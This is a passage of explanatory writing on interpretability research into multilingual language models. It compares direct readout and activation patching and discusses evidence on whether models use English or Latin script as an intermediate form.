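The choice of method can affect conclusions about how multilingual models work. Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied direct readout to Llama 2 and found English tokens in the middle layers while the model processed other languages. This could mean that the model works in English and translates at the end. Dumas and colleagues (2024) moved states between prompts and argued instead that the middle layers represent concepts in a language-neutral form.

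These findings are compatible because direct readout has to express every state in vocabulary tokens. Suppose a state has three entries, for the concept of a flower, for English and for French. The unembedding computes

score of *flower* = 1.2 × concept + English

score of *fleur* = 1.0 × concept + French

For the state (2, 0, 0), the scores are 2.4 and 2.0, so the English word ranks first although the state favours neither language. If a later layer sets the French entry to 3, *fleur* scores 5.0 and the English word stays at 2.4. The English word ranked first earlier only because its unembedding vector matches the concept more closely, and the model never used English as an intermediate step.

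If injecting the same state into a prompt that calls for a German word produced *Blume*, the state must have carried the concept, and the target prompt must have determined the language. The state might hold a language-neutral concept, or it might hold the English word *flower*, which later layers translate into German. An ambiguous word would better distinguish the two. If the model represented a riverbank by the English word *bank*, injecting that state into a French prompt should sometimes produce *banque*, the word for a financial bank, a mistake that a language-neutral concept of a riverbank shouldn't cause.

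Newer evidence suggests that readouts can show intermediate forms other than English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese, depending on the target language. The paper's own experiments concern writing systems. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, direct readout from layer 20 upwards shows *ka*, *adu* and *va*. These pieces of the word's Latin spelling, *kaduva*, appear before the Devanagari characters. Llama 3.1 8B showed Latin pieces in its upper layers with all five target scripts tested.

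Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that Latin script acts as a shared base from which models produce other scripts. The readouts alone can't establish this, for the same reason as with *flower* and *fleur*. The vocabulary may also bias the readouts. Gurgurov and colleagues note that Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into smaller pieces, so a readout may be able to show a whole Latin syllable but only a fragment of the Devanagari one.

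Their interventions give stronger evidence about how the model chooses a script. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the outputs of five late attention heads from the Devanagari run into the Latin one. The model switched to Devanagari in 36% of cases when they did this only for the first new token, and in all cases when they continued for later tokens. Copying the outputs of five random heads did not have this effect. For switching from Devanagari to Latin letters, no small group of heads stood out.

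Adding the difference between the average states for the two scripts at every layer could also change the script while largely preserving the meaning. A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic usually turned other non-Latin scripts, such as Greek and Thai, into Latin. The reverse direction was less predictable and sometimes pushed French towards Arabic script and Polish towards Cyrillic.

These experiments show that script is partly separable from meaning and that a few heads can switch the output away from Latin, which supports the idea that Latin is a default output script. They don't establish whether writing Devanagari depends on an intermediate Latin spelling. To test that, one could erase the directions for *ka*, *adu* and *va* from the intermediate states, run the remaining layers and check whether the model still writes the word correctly in Devanagari.
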